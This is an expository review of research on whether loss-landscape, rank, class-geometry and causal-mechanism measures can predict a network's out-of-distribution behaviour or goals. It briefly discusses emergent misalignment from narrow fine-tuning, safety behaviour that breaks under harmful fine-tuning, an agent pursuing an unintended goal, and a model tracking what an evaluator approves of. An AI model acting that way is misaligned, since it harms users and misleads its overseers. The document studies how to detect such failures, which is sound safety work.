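The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly the set of weights with loss below ε shrinks as ε decreases. For one weight with loss *w*², that set has length 2√ε. Halving ε divides the length by √2, or 2^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss *w*⁴, λ is 1/4. In the two-weight network above, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so rescaling does not affect it. For large networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained ones and averaging the rise in loss, so the estimate is related to average-case sharpness.

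The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. If two solutions fit *n* training examples equally well and their LLCs differ by Δλ, the one with the lower LLC is roughly *n*^Δλ times more probable. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that factor is about a million. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the theory also predicts which solution ordinary training produces.

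In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the idea on transformers that learn to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The omitted sequences served as OOD data, on which only a model that checks the nesting is right.

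The researchers used models that had learned each rule to look for training sequences that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They then added similar sequences to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version. Mean OOD accuracy was 31% with the original data. Adding sequences that raised the LLC of the nesting rule cut it to 0.4%, and every model learned the counting rule. A second set, meant to make counting less favourable, raised mean accuracy to 50%, but unexpectedly did so by lowering the LLC of the nesting rule more than that of the counting rule.

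Both rules give the same answer on all the added sequences, so the change in behaviour cannot have come from new information about the intended rule. This is good evidence that the LLC is related to which rule a model learns. But the researchers chose the sequences using models whose OOD behaviour they already knew. A developer with a single trained model could estimate its LLC but could not tell from the estimate whether the model checks nesting or counts, let alone which rule was intended.

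### Language models and safety behaviour

No published study appears to have tested directly whether sharpness or the LLC predicts which goal an agent will pursue on new inputs. For language models, there is little evidence even on whether they predict accuracy. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had barely studied the link between sharpness and generalization for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights.

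Research on robots comes somewhat closer to the question of goals. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its hypothesis is that fine-tuning to a flatter minimum helps the robot follow instructions when the combination of scene and instruction was absent from the fine-tuning data. Even if flatter training helps, the results with SAM show that a developer could not infer from this that sharpness would identify a finished model that ignores its instructions.

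*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for differences between minima in models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as risky financial advice. Varying the learning schedule did not lead to solutions with meaningfully different behavior. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The study did not measure sharpness, so it cannot show whether flatter solutions would have been safer.

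Other researchers perturb the weights of a safety-trained language model and measure its safety instead of its training loss. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a "safety basin", a region of weights in which the model remains safe, and a score called VISAGE that measures the basin's size. Models with higher scores need more harmful fine-tuning data before their safety behaviour breaks down. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stays safe under much larger changes along the direction in which safety training moved its weights than along certain harmful directions, so random perturbations could miss the direction in which the model is most fragile. These results concern changes to the weights, and a model with a wide basin could still carry out a harmful request of a kind that its safety training did not cover.

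## Effective rank in 108 language models

Effective rank counts how many directions a matrix makes substantial use of. The matrix can hold a model's weights or its representations of a set of inputs, so effective rank, like sharpness, needs only one model and no OOD data. Research on image models suggested that a higher effective rank means a better model. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models under varied conditions to test whether this holds for them too.

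### Counting directions

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each and an entropy of ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6. The ordinary rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values, is 4 in both cases.

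Some researchers compute effective rank from squared singular values, which are proportional to the variance along each direction if the data is centred on zero. In the second example, squaring changes the shares to about 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the effective rank drops to 1.3. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A related measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. It is the exponent α estimated by modeling the *i*th largest variance as proportional to *i*^(−α). If α is 1, the second and third directions have one half and one third of the first direction's variance. If α is 2, they have one quarter and one ninth. A higher α therefore usually goes with a lower effective rank.

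The choice of matrix also matters. Kulkarni and colleagues concentrate on the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a language model's final activations into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). These weights are fixed once training ends, but a matrix of representations has one row per input, so its rank also depends on the inputs.

### Where the hope came from

Self-supervised training teaches an image network without labels, typically by making its outputs similar for two altered versions of the same photograph. Sometimes the outputs collapse into a few directions, which makes different photographs hard to tell apart. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) proposed using the effective rank of the outputs to detect this. A linear classifier trained on the outputs cannot add directions that they lack, so a low rank limits its accuracy.

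Garrido and colleagues tested the measure on 110 models trained with five methods. Among models trained with the same method, higher-rank models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, the training collection, and on most other photo collections. When they chose training settings by picking the run with the highest rank, ImageNet accuracy was on average within half a point of what they got using labels. Choosing with α-ReQ was less reliable, and in one case led to a learning rate that gave 36.2% accuracy when 59.7% was possible.

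For each new dataset, the researchers trained a fresh classifier on labelled examples, so these tests measured how useful the network's features were rather than how well a fixed model performs on new data. They also warned that one should compare only runs of the same method, and that a high rank is necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it.

Later work supports both warnings. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) computed these measures for 260 image models and six datasets. Across all the models, effective rank had a rank correlation with accuracy of only 0.09 to 0.46. Within a single type of architecture, the correlation was statistically significant in 23 of 24 cases and reached 0.94. But wider networks have more dimensions, which allows a higher effective rank. When the researchers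 divided the rank by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. Much of the original correlation may therefore have come from larger networks being more accurate. α-ReQ was unstable because the estimate depends on which part of the spectrum one fits. On several datasets, models with α further below 1 tended to be more accurate, contrary to the idea that an α near 1 is best.

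In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026), effective rank rose while networks were getting worse. Kakati trained small image networks on synthetic pictures and measured how well a linear readout could recover the factors that had generated each picture, such as its overall intensity. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, though the training loss kept falling. The networks had lost one combination of the factors, but effective rank rose because their features had spread more evenly over the available directions. In every run that declined, the saved copy with the highest effective rank came from after the drop began. The evidence comes from one image generator and mainly one training method, so it does not establish how common such declines are.

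### The 108 models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained language models of six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million parameters, on the Pile, a large text collection. The models followed the design of OLMo, an openly documented model family. Each size had 18 variants, which differed in batch size (how many sequences the model processes before each update), weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights), learning rate or amount of data. The in-distribution test used text from the Pile, and the main OOD test used computer code. Both measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

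OOD loss closely followed ID loss, much as image classifiers' accuracy on new data often follows their accuracy on the original data. Effective rank was far less informative. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with an ID loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the smallest models with a loss around 6.5.

The table gives rank correlations between effective rank and loss. A negative value means models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss.

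| Adjustment | Unembedding, ID loss | Unembedding, OOD loss | Representations, ID loss | Representations, OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | −0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Model size and data, linear fit | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Model size and data, standard scaling law | −0.72 | −0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Without adjustment, a high effective rank goes with better performance when measured in the unembedding matrix and with worse performance when measured in the final representations. Both relations nearly vanish after a linear adjustment for model size and data. They remain after an adjustment with a standard scaling law, which predicts loss from the same two quantities, but become weak after an adjustment for all the training settings, which a developer already knows. Adding the rank of the unembedding matrix to a prediction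 based on model size, compute and data did not improve the prediction.

The largest models are a partial exception. With the other settings held constant, the correlation for the unembedding matrix was close to zero in the two smallest sizes but −0.48 in the 75-million-parameter models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which keeps rank high while raising the loss. There were only 18 models of each size, so the trend is uncertain, but rank may be more informative in larger models.

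### How training settings change the rank

Kulkarni and colleagues mostly varied one setting at a time, which helps to explain why rank and loss so often part ways.

| Change in training | Rank of the unembedding matrix | ID loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | depends on model size |
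| Learning rate kept higher at the end | rises | rises |
| More data, with larger batches | rises | falls |

With small batches, common tokens may dominate each update and push the rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more tokens and preserve the differences between rows, but beyond some point they no longer improve learning. The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the researchers increased batch size along with the amount of data to keep the number of updates manageable. The larger batches alone could have raised the rank.

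Changes in architecture can also raise rank without consistently improving performance. Using the same weights to read and predict tokens raised the rank at the smallest and largest model sizes, but the loss rose from 6.68 to 6.78 in the 4-million-parameter model and fell from 4.62 to 4.59 in the 75-million-parameter model.

An association found while varying only one setting can therefore be misleading. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), for example, reports that higher learning rates gave small language models both a higher representation rank and better accuracy after further training. Rank takes little compute to measure and might be a useful guide to accuracy within that set of runs, but the learning rate could have affected rank and accuracy separately.

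Rank did help predict the damage from quantization, in which developers store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a very low rank but a good loss, and their loss rose sharply after quantization. An ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness. The relation between rank and this damage was much less consistent in the largest models.

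### Low rank and late decline

Some small language models get worse towards the end of training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, attribute this to a bottleneck in the final layer. A model with few dimensions cannot accurately represent the many patterns of next-token probabilities found in text. They found that models with fewer than 1,000 dimensions tend to develop degenerate representations late in training, and their performance falls.

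Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether low rank is enough to cause the decline. Earlier work had relied almost entirely on Pythia, another open family of models, so they trained an OLMo model that matched the 14-million-parameter Pythia model except in how its attention layers were arranged. The Pythia model's loss rose near the end of training as its rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. Another OLMo model of the same size, trained on less data with small batches, gradually reached a much lower rank, but its loss did not rise.

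Low rank is therefore not enough to cause a late decline. Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that it is not necessary for one, but this comparison does not include a model that declined while its rank stayed high. A sudden fall in rank may still be a reason to inspect a training run, since it coincided with the decline in Pythia. However, it would be a mistake to stop a run only because its rank is falling, as some of the best models had a fairly low rank.

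### Rank across the stages of training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies much larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and follows the same models through training instead of comparing finished ones. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues gave the model about 15,000 passages of web text and computed the effective rank and α-ReQ of its final-layer representations of the last token. They used squared singular values, so their numbers are not comparable with those of Kulkarni and colleagues.

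During pretraining, the initial training on general text, effective rank collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. While rank grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement in answering factual questions came while rank was falling. Across the saved stages of six models, accuracy on science questions correlated negatively with effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89). This is the opposite of what the image research would suggest. However, accuracy also improved while rank was rising, and both changed with training time.

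A model needs more than its strongest directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

The researchers then measured rank in an 8-billion-parameter model during three further stages of training. Rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and during preference training, in which it learns from pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. Rank fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers associate the rises with better ID performance and worse OOD robustness, but they tested robustness in a separate experiment on a smaller model.

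For that experiment, they took copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured robustness as loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of chat responses. Copies with longer pretraining had a higher rank before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, these copies had a lower loss on held-out Anthropic conversations, but their loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or rose slightly.

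Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a second version of each copy on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge the two versions' answers to general instructions. As pretraining went on, the Anthropic-trained version's win rate fell from 14% to 9%. The choice of fine-tuning data therefore came to matter more, but the Anthropic-trained version did not necessarily get worse in absolute terms, since the AlpacaFarm version may have improved faster.

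In this experiment, Li and colleagues varied the length of pretraining. They did not test whether the rise in rank during fine-tuning reduces robustness, and they ran no corresponding test for preference training. They describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Kulkarni and colleagues' main result is that a higher rank of the unembedding matrix goes with lower OOD loss, while Li and colleagues' is that a higher rank of representations goes with worse OOD robustness. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern the ranks of different things. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that a higher rank of representations went with higher loss before they adjusted for training settings. Li and colleagues did not adjust for the length of pretraining, so their results are compatible with rank being a by-product of training.

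The studies differ on whether a model's rank before fine-tuning affects how well it performs afterwards. Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages, then measured loss on the original Pile text, which was unlike the fine-tuning data. After they adjusted for the training settings, the correlations between this loss and representation rank before fine-tuning were 0.02 and −0.05. This counts against the idea that a high rank itself makes a model fragile, but only for models less than a tenth the size of the one Li and colleagues fine-tuned.

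Some evidence suggests that training settings also shape the geometry of larger models. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained models with up to 3.57 billion parameters and found that runs with the same loss but different batch sizes had different patterns of variance in their activations. Runs whose variance, measured early in training, fell off more slowly across the weaker directions tended to need less data to reach a target loss, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 in the larger models. Each correlation compared only a few batch sizes within one model design, and the outcome was training efficiency, not performance on a new distribution.

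### Rank and safety behaviour

Neither the 108-model study nor the study of training stages measured whether a model refuses harmful requests or pursues the intended goal. The conversations about harmlessness were used only to measure loss, and a model can predict most tokens of a refusal well but still comply with the request when it writes its own answer.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) studies safety behaviour more directly. It compares models fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples that its method ranked most damaging to safety with models fine-tuned on the 1,000 ranked least damaging. For each layer, it computes the effective rank of a matrix derived from the model's representations of harmful instructions. In all three models tested, the damaging examples led to a higher rank, especially in deeper layers. However, the paper measured rank after fine-tuning had already made the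 models less safe. Higher rank also accompanied worse behaviour here, whereas in the image research it usually accompanied better performance, so a developer without labels would not know whether to treat a rise or a fall in rank as a warning.

The formula also leaves out what each direction represents. A model that represents what will help the user could have the same effective rank as one that represents what an evaluator will approve of.

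## Geometry of image classes in a network's last layers

An image classifier's training images come in labelled classes, so researchers can measure the shape of each class, a more specific measure than effective rank. Chou and colleagues used such measurements in one of the most direct attempts so far to forecast OOD failure from ID data alone. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease long before anyone understood the biology. They call a source-only signal that helps predict later failure a "marker".

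### Classes as clouds of points

Just before its final layer, a classifier represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions. Photographs of cats form one cloud of points and photographs of dogs form another. The final layer can separate cats from dogs if a flat boundary fits between the two clouds.

To measure how easily one fits, Chou and colleagues imagine projecting both clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions, much as a lamp projects an object's shadow onto a wall. Compact clouds that are far apart usually have separate shadows, while the shadows of bulky clouds tend to overlap. The critical number of neurons, *N*, is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the shadows at least half the time. A low *N* means that the classes are easy to separate. For *P* classes,

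*N* = *P* · *D* / [Ψ · (1 + 1/*R*²)].

The other three quantities describe the clouds:

- The effective dimension, *D*, is roughly the number of directions in which the points of a class vary.
- The effective radius, *R*, is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin.
- The effective utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1, and falls when a network shrinks its clouds without making them easier to separate.

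The following invented values show how each quantity affects two classes.

| Clouds | *D* | *R* | Ψ | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Half the dimension | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Half the radius | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Half the radius, with lower utility | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

All three measures give extra weight to the points that matter most for placing a boundary. The calculation picks a random direction, finds the combination of points from the two clouds that matters most for that direction, and averages the results over many directions. The participation ratio is a simpler measure that doesn't take the boundary into account. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of a class along one direction. Four equal variances give 4, and variances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9.

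According to the formula, a low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but a network can lower the dimension by discarding differences it does not need for telling those classes apart. A network trained only to tell cars from birds could ignore the shape of the headlights, which would later help to tell one model of car from another.

### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues first trained networks of several designs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, weight decay and random seed, and made sure every network had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. The OOD data was mainly CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes.

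A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no outputs for these new classes, so the researchers trained a new linear classifier on the network's frozen features, using labelled CIFAR-100 images, as in the RankMe tests. They used the classifier's accuracy to measure OOD performance, so "failure" here means that the features are a poor basis for learning new classes.

The table gives the correlation of OOD performance with ID accuracy and with effective dimension, from the poster that Chou and colleagues presented.

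| Network design | ID accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Networks with a higher effective dimension did better on the new classes, and those with a higher utility generally did too. The poster's text mistakenly states the opposite, but its own correlations are positive, and an earlier version of the work, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, also links compressed classes to poor results. The pattern held across network sizes, with a different optimizer, and with shrunken ImageNet photographs as the OOD data. It was about as strong when the researchers measured the clouds on the training images, so a developer could compute the markers without held-out data.

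High dimension is a good sign only in networks that have learned the task. Untrained networks also have a very high dimension, because they have not organized the images by class, and they generalize poorly. The comparison therefore makes sense only between trained networks with similar ID accuracy.

An earlier experiment suggests that a network can fit its training task so closely that its features work less well on new classes. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) adjusted a setting that controls how much training changes a network's internal features. As they increased it, accuracy on the new CIFAR-100 classes first rose and then dropped sharply. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images kept improving, so neither test would have revealed the problem.

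Chou and colleagues suggest that classes become compressed when a network relies on shortcuts. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them, for example, needs few features. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the networks with compressed classes relied on shortcuts, and they leave establishing a rigorous connection to future work.

### Neural collapse and numerical rank

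Other researchers had already studied compression with different measures. Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, for each class's points to gather around a single centre while the centres spread out as evenly as possible. The usual measure, NC1, compares variation within classes to variation between them, so a low value means strong collapse.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of one network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for classifying new kinds of object (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space where unfamiliar images stand out, but they preserve less of the variation that classifying new objects might require. A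 developer who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar inputs might therefore prefer a network with stronger collapse.

A layer's numerical rank is the number of directions whose variance is at least some small fraction of the largest, such as a thousandth. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that the rank of a network's deeper layers can fall to about the number of classes within the first few dozen training steps. These layers form a "tunnel" that compresses the representations and makes them less useful for OOD data.

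Tunnels are not universal, however. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and found strong tunnels in 39, medium ones in 13, and weak or negligible ones in 12. Training on more classes, larger images or randomly altered copies of the images made the tunnels weaker. Among the widely used ImageNet networks they examined, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. They warn against generalizing from small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which Chou and colleagues used for training in their first experiment.

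Most of this earlier work compared layers within a network, but a developer choosing a model has to compare different networks. When Chou and colleagues used the older measures to compare their CIFAR-10 networks, neural collapse was a less consistent predictor than effective dimension. Numerical rank did well in most cases, and the participation ratio was about as reliable as the group's own measures.

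### Choosing between pretrained models

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues used 20 network designs from PyTorch, a software library that offers two sets of trained weights for each design. The second set, v2, always has higher ImageNet accuracy, so most developers would choose it. If one set's effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the measurement error, the researchers predicted that it would do better on new classes. Otherwise they made no prediction.

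They then trained new linear classifiers on nine other collections, including photographs of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. Their published table covers the 14 designs for which the markers gave a prediction, or 126 comparisons. The markers predicted the better weights correctly in 92 of these (73%), while ID accuracy did so in only about 32%. The researchers report 37% for ID accuracy, but that figure apparently covers all 20 designs.

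Three of the designs show how much the results varied. The last column counts correct predictions across all nine collections.

| Design and weights | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_X 1.6GF, v1 | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 8 of 9 |
| RegNet_X 1.6GF, v2 | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7% | 40.5% | 23.0% | |
| WideResNet 50, v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 27.6% | 8 of 9 |
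| WideResNet 50, v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 28.0% | |
| Vision transformer H_14, v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.9% | 1 of 9 |
| Vision transformer H_14, v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% | |

For the RegNet model, choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy would have meant scoring 13 points lower on cars and 17 lower on aircraft. Using the markers would have prevented this mistake. But the markers were right in only 1 of 9 predictions for H_14 and 4 of 9 for L_16, the two largest vision transformers. In these models, v2 had more compressed classes but still did better on most new collections.

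The transformers may differ from the other designs because of how their two sets of weights were trained. Both start from the same kind of pretrained network, but v1 adds only a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, while v2 continues training the whole network on ImageNet. Without the three transformers, the markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons. But a developer would have had no obvious reason to exclude them in advance, and large transformers are closer to today's leading models than the other designs are.

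The 73% result is also less impressive because always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers pointed to v1 in 13 of the 14 designs, so their whole advantage over this rule comes from WideResNet, where they pointed to v2. The comparisons are not independent either, since eight of the 14 designs belong to the RegNet family. The poster also includes a fifteenth design, ResNeXt, with 5 correct predictions out of 9, which would lower the overall result to 72%.

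Differences in training could explain why v1 usually did better. PyTorch's release notes, *torchvision 0.13.0*, attribute its refreshed weights to a single new recipe. That recipe includes label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class (PyTorch, *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives*). Harun, Gallardo and Kanan cite evidence that label smoothing strengthens neural collapse, and *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) cites earlier work in which it made features less useful for new tasks. The new recipe may therefore have both compressed the classes and harmed transfer. If so, the markers mostly reflected which recipe produced the weights, and a developer who knew the recipe would have learned little more from the geometry.

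Other geometric markers did about equally well. Chou and colleagues repeated the test with neural collapse, numerical rank, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone or in pairs, and accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%. Some combinations slightly beat effective dimension and utility. These results support the idea that compression matters, but the more elaborate measures had no clear advantage in this test.

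How new the classes are also seems to matter. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, the markers were right for only 4 of the 14 designs, while ID accuracy was right for 11. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so a network that does well on ImageNet has kept the relevant differences between breeds. On flowers, the markers were right for 13 of the 14 designs.

The disadvantage of compressed classes can be temporary. When the researchers retrained whole networks, rather than only a new final layer, on flowers or cars, v1 sometimes learned faster, but both sets of weights reached similar accuracy.

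### Corrupted images and curvature

The markers did not carry over to a different kind of shift, when Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted photographs of the same ten classes. They kept the original classifier because it still applies to those classes. ID accuracy was the best predictor, although not in every case, and the link between compression and failure did not hold. A developer would have to know whether to expect new classes or corrupted images before deciding which measure to trust.

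Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report that other geometric measures do predict accuracy on corrupted images. For each class, they link two images in a graph if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in representation space, and compute two numbers from the graph.

The first, a "torsion" score, is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links. The score is related to the number of ways to connect all the points without forming a loop. A chain of three points has one such way and a triangle has three, so a graph with many alternative routes tends to score higher.

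The second is Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which for two linked points *u* and *v* is

κ = 1 − *W*/*d*,

where *d* is the distance between the points along the graph and *W* is the average distance one would have to move *u*'s neighbours to turn them into *v*'s. If *d* is 1 and *W* is 0.5, the curvature is 0.5, which means that the neighbourhoods are closer together than the points themselves. If *W* is 1.2, the curvature is −0.2. Hazratian and Zia expected that in a class with high curvature, a small corruption would be less likely to move an image away from others of its kind.

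Their main experiment used saved copies of a network from different stages of its training on CIFAR-10. Copies with lower torsion (rank correlation −0.88) and higher curvature (0.68) were more accurate on shifted data. When they shuffled the labels or rewired the graphs, the correlations collapsed or reversed, so the scores depend on how the images of each class are arranged.

However, two simpler statistics did better in the same comparison. The average length of the representation vectors had a correlation of −0.91, and anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the vectors are spread across directions, had a correlation of 0.93. The comparison did not include ID accuracy, which was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images in the other study.

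Training time is another possible explanation. Accuracy on shifted data generally improves as a network trains, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with it. Hazratian and Zia used the scores to choose a copy of the network. Selecting by torsion gave the copy from epoch 199, which had the best accuracy, 89.8%, but it came from the end of training, where a developer would have looked anyway. Selecting by curvature alone gave the copy from epoch 60, with 71.3%, and a combined score gave one with 86.3%.

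The two studies are compatible, even though one links failure to compressed classes and the other links success to simple, coherent ones. Chou and colleagues compared separately trained networks on new classes, using a new classifier. Hazratian and Zia mainly compared stages of the same training run on familiar classes, and they recommend their combined score only for comparisons within a run. Both methods need ID class labels to sort the images into clouds or graphs.

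### What a test for goals would need

Neither study involved agents or goals. Chou and colleagues call extending their approach to language models and reinforcement learning an open challenge, and suggest first identifying the relevant failures in each field.

The first difficulty would be deciding which inputs belong in the same cloud. Unlike the images in a labeled collection, an agent's experiences don't come sorted by the goals they might serve. Suppose a researcher studying the CoinRun agent put all the moments when it reaches the coin in one cloud, and all the moments when it reaches the end of the level in another. In the training levels these are the same moments, so the two clouds would be identical, and so would every geometric measure of them. The clouds would differ only on levels where the coin is somewhere else, so the researcher would need those levels in advance and would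 still have to decide which cloud represents success.

A marker might still work indirectly. An agent that has learned to run right could discard details of the coin's appearance, which might lower the dimension of some cloud. To test this, researchers would need many agents that perform equally well in training but pursue different goals elsewhere, and a record of what each one did. Brown and Young's 108 maze agents could be a starting point. Researchers would also have to check whether the marker predicts anything that the training recipe does not, since the comparison of PyTorch models leaves this in doubt.

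They would also have to score the agents' own choices, because the accuracy of a new linear classifier would show only whether the coin's position can be read from an agent's activations. An agent could represent the coin well and still run past it.

For language models, researchers could form clouds from concepts, such as harmful and harmless requests. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses related measures to follow concepts as a model reasons, and describes such work on language models as nascent. Tight, well-separated clouds would be hard to interpret as a safety signal, because they could mean that the model represents harm clearly or that it has learned to recognize a few typical phrasings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar problem with geometric measures in general, since a loss of rank and a shift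 in the clouds' position can both fit the same pattern of failures. It concludes that a useful measure has to distinguish between such explanations.

The medical analogy also depends on a record of outcomes. Doctors learned what high cholesterol meant by seeing which patients later fell ill. Chou and colleagues could do the same with networks because they had labels for the new images. To find a marker for wrong goals, researchers would need models whose goals were already known to be right or wrong on new inputs.

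## Predicting behaviour from a mechanism found inside the model

One approach is to work out how a model solves a task, then check whether it solves new inputs in the same way. This is more ambitious than measuring sharpness, rank or class geometry, which summarize a model without explaining how it reaches its answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025) tested whether this check helps predict a language model's errors.

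### Swapping activations

In one task, the model has to decide whether a price lies within a range, for example "Does the following item cost between $8 and $12? Item: $6". Earlier research suggested that language models solve this with two checks, one for each limit, and answer "yes" if the price passes both. The result of each check is a causal variable, a quantity inside the model that helps determine its answer.

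An ordinary probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activations from one run (the source) into the other (the base).

| Prompt | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: between 8 and 12, item 6 | no | yes | no |
| Source: between 5 and 9, item 7 | yes | yes | yes |

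If the copied part holds the result of the lower-limit check, the base run now has "yes" for both checks, so the model should answer "yes" even though 6 is not between 8 and 12. Copying the result of the upper-limit check should change nothing, because it is the same in both runs.

A variable usually corresponds to a few directions in the space of activations, not to particular neurons. If *h* is the vector of activations and the columns of *R* are those directions, the swap is

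*h*_new = *h*_base + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

With *h*_base = (0.2, 3), *h*_source = (0.9, −1) and the first axis as the only direction, the result is (0.9, 3). A method called distributed alignment search adjusts *R* until the swaps produce the answers the hypothesis predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of ID prompts that the model had answered correctly.

### Two ways to predict errors

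Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses the new input as the source. Suppose the new prompt uses lira signs instead of dollar signs and asks whether a price of 7 is between 5 and 9, and the model answers "yes". If the model used its usual mechanism, its lower-limit and upper-limit checks both gave "yes". The method copies the lower-limit result into, say, ten familiar prompts to which the model correctly answers "no" only because the price is too low. If nine of those answers change to "yes", the score is 0.9 and the original answer is probably right. If only three change, the model probably reached its "yes" another way, and the answer is less trustworthy. The method tests the upper-limit check in the same way.

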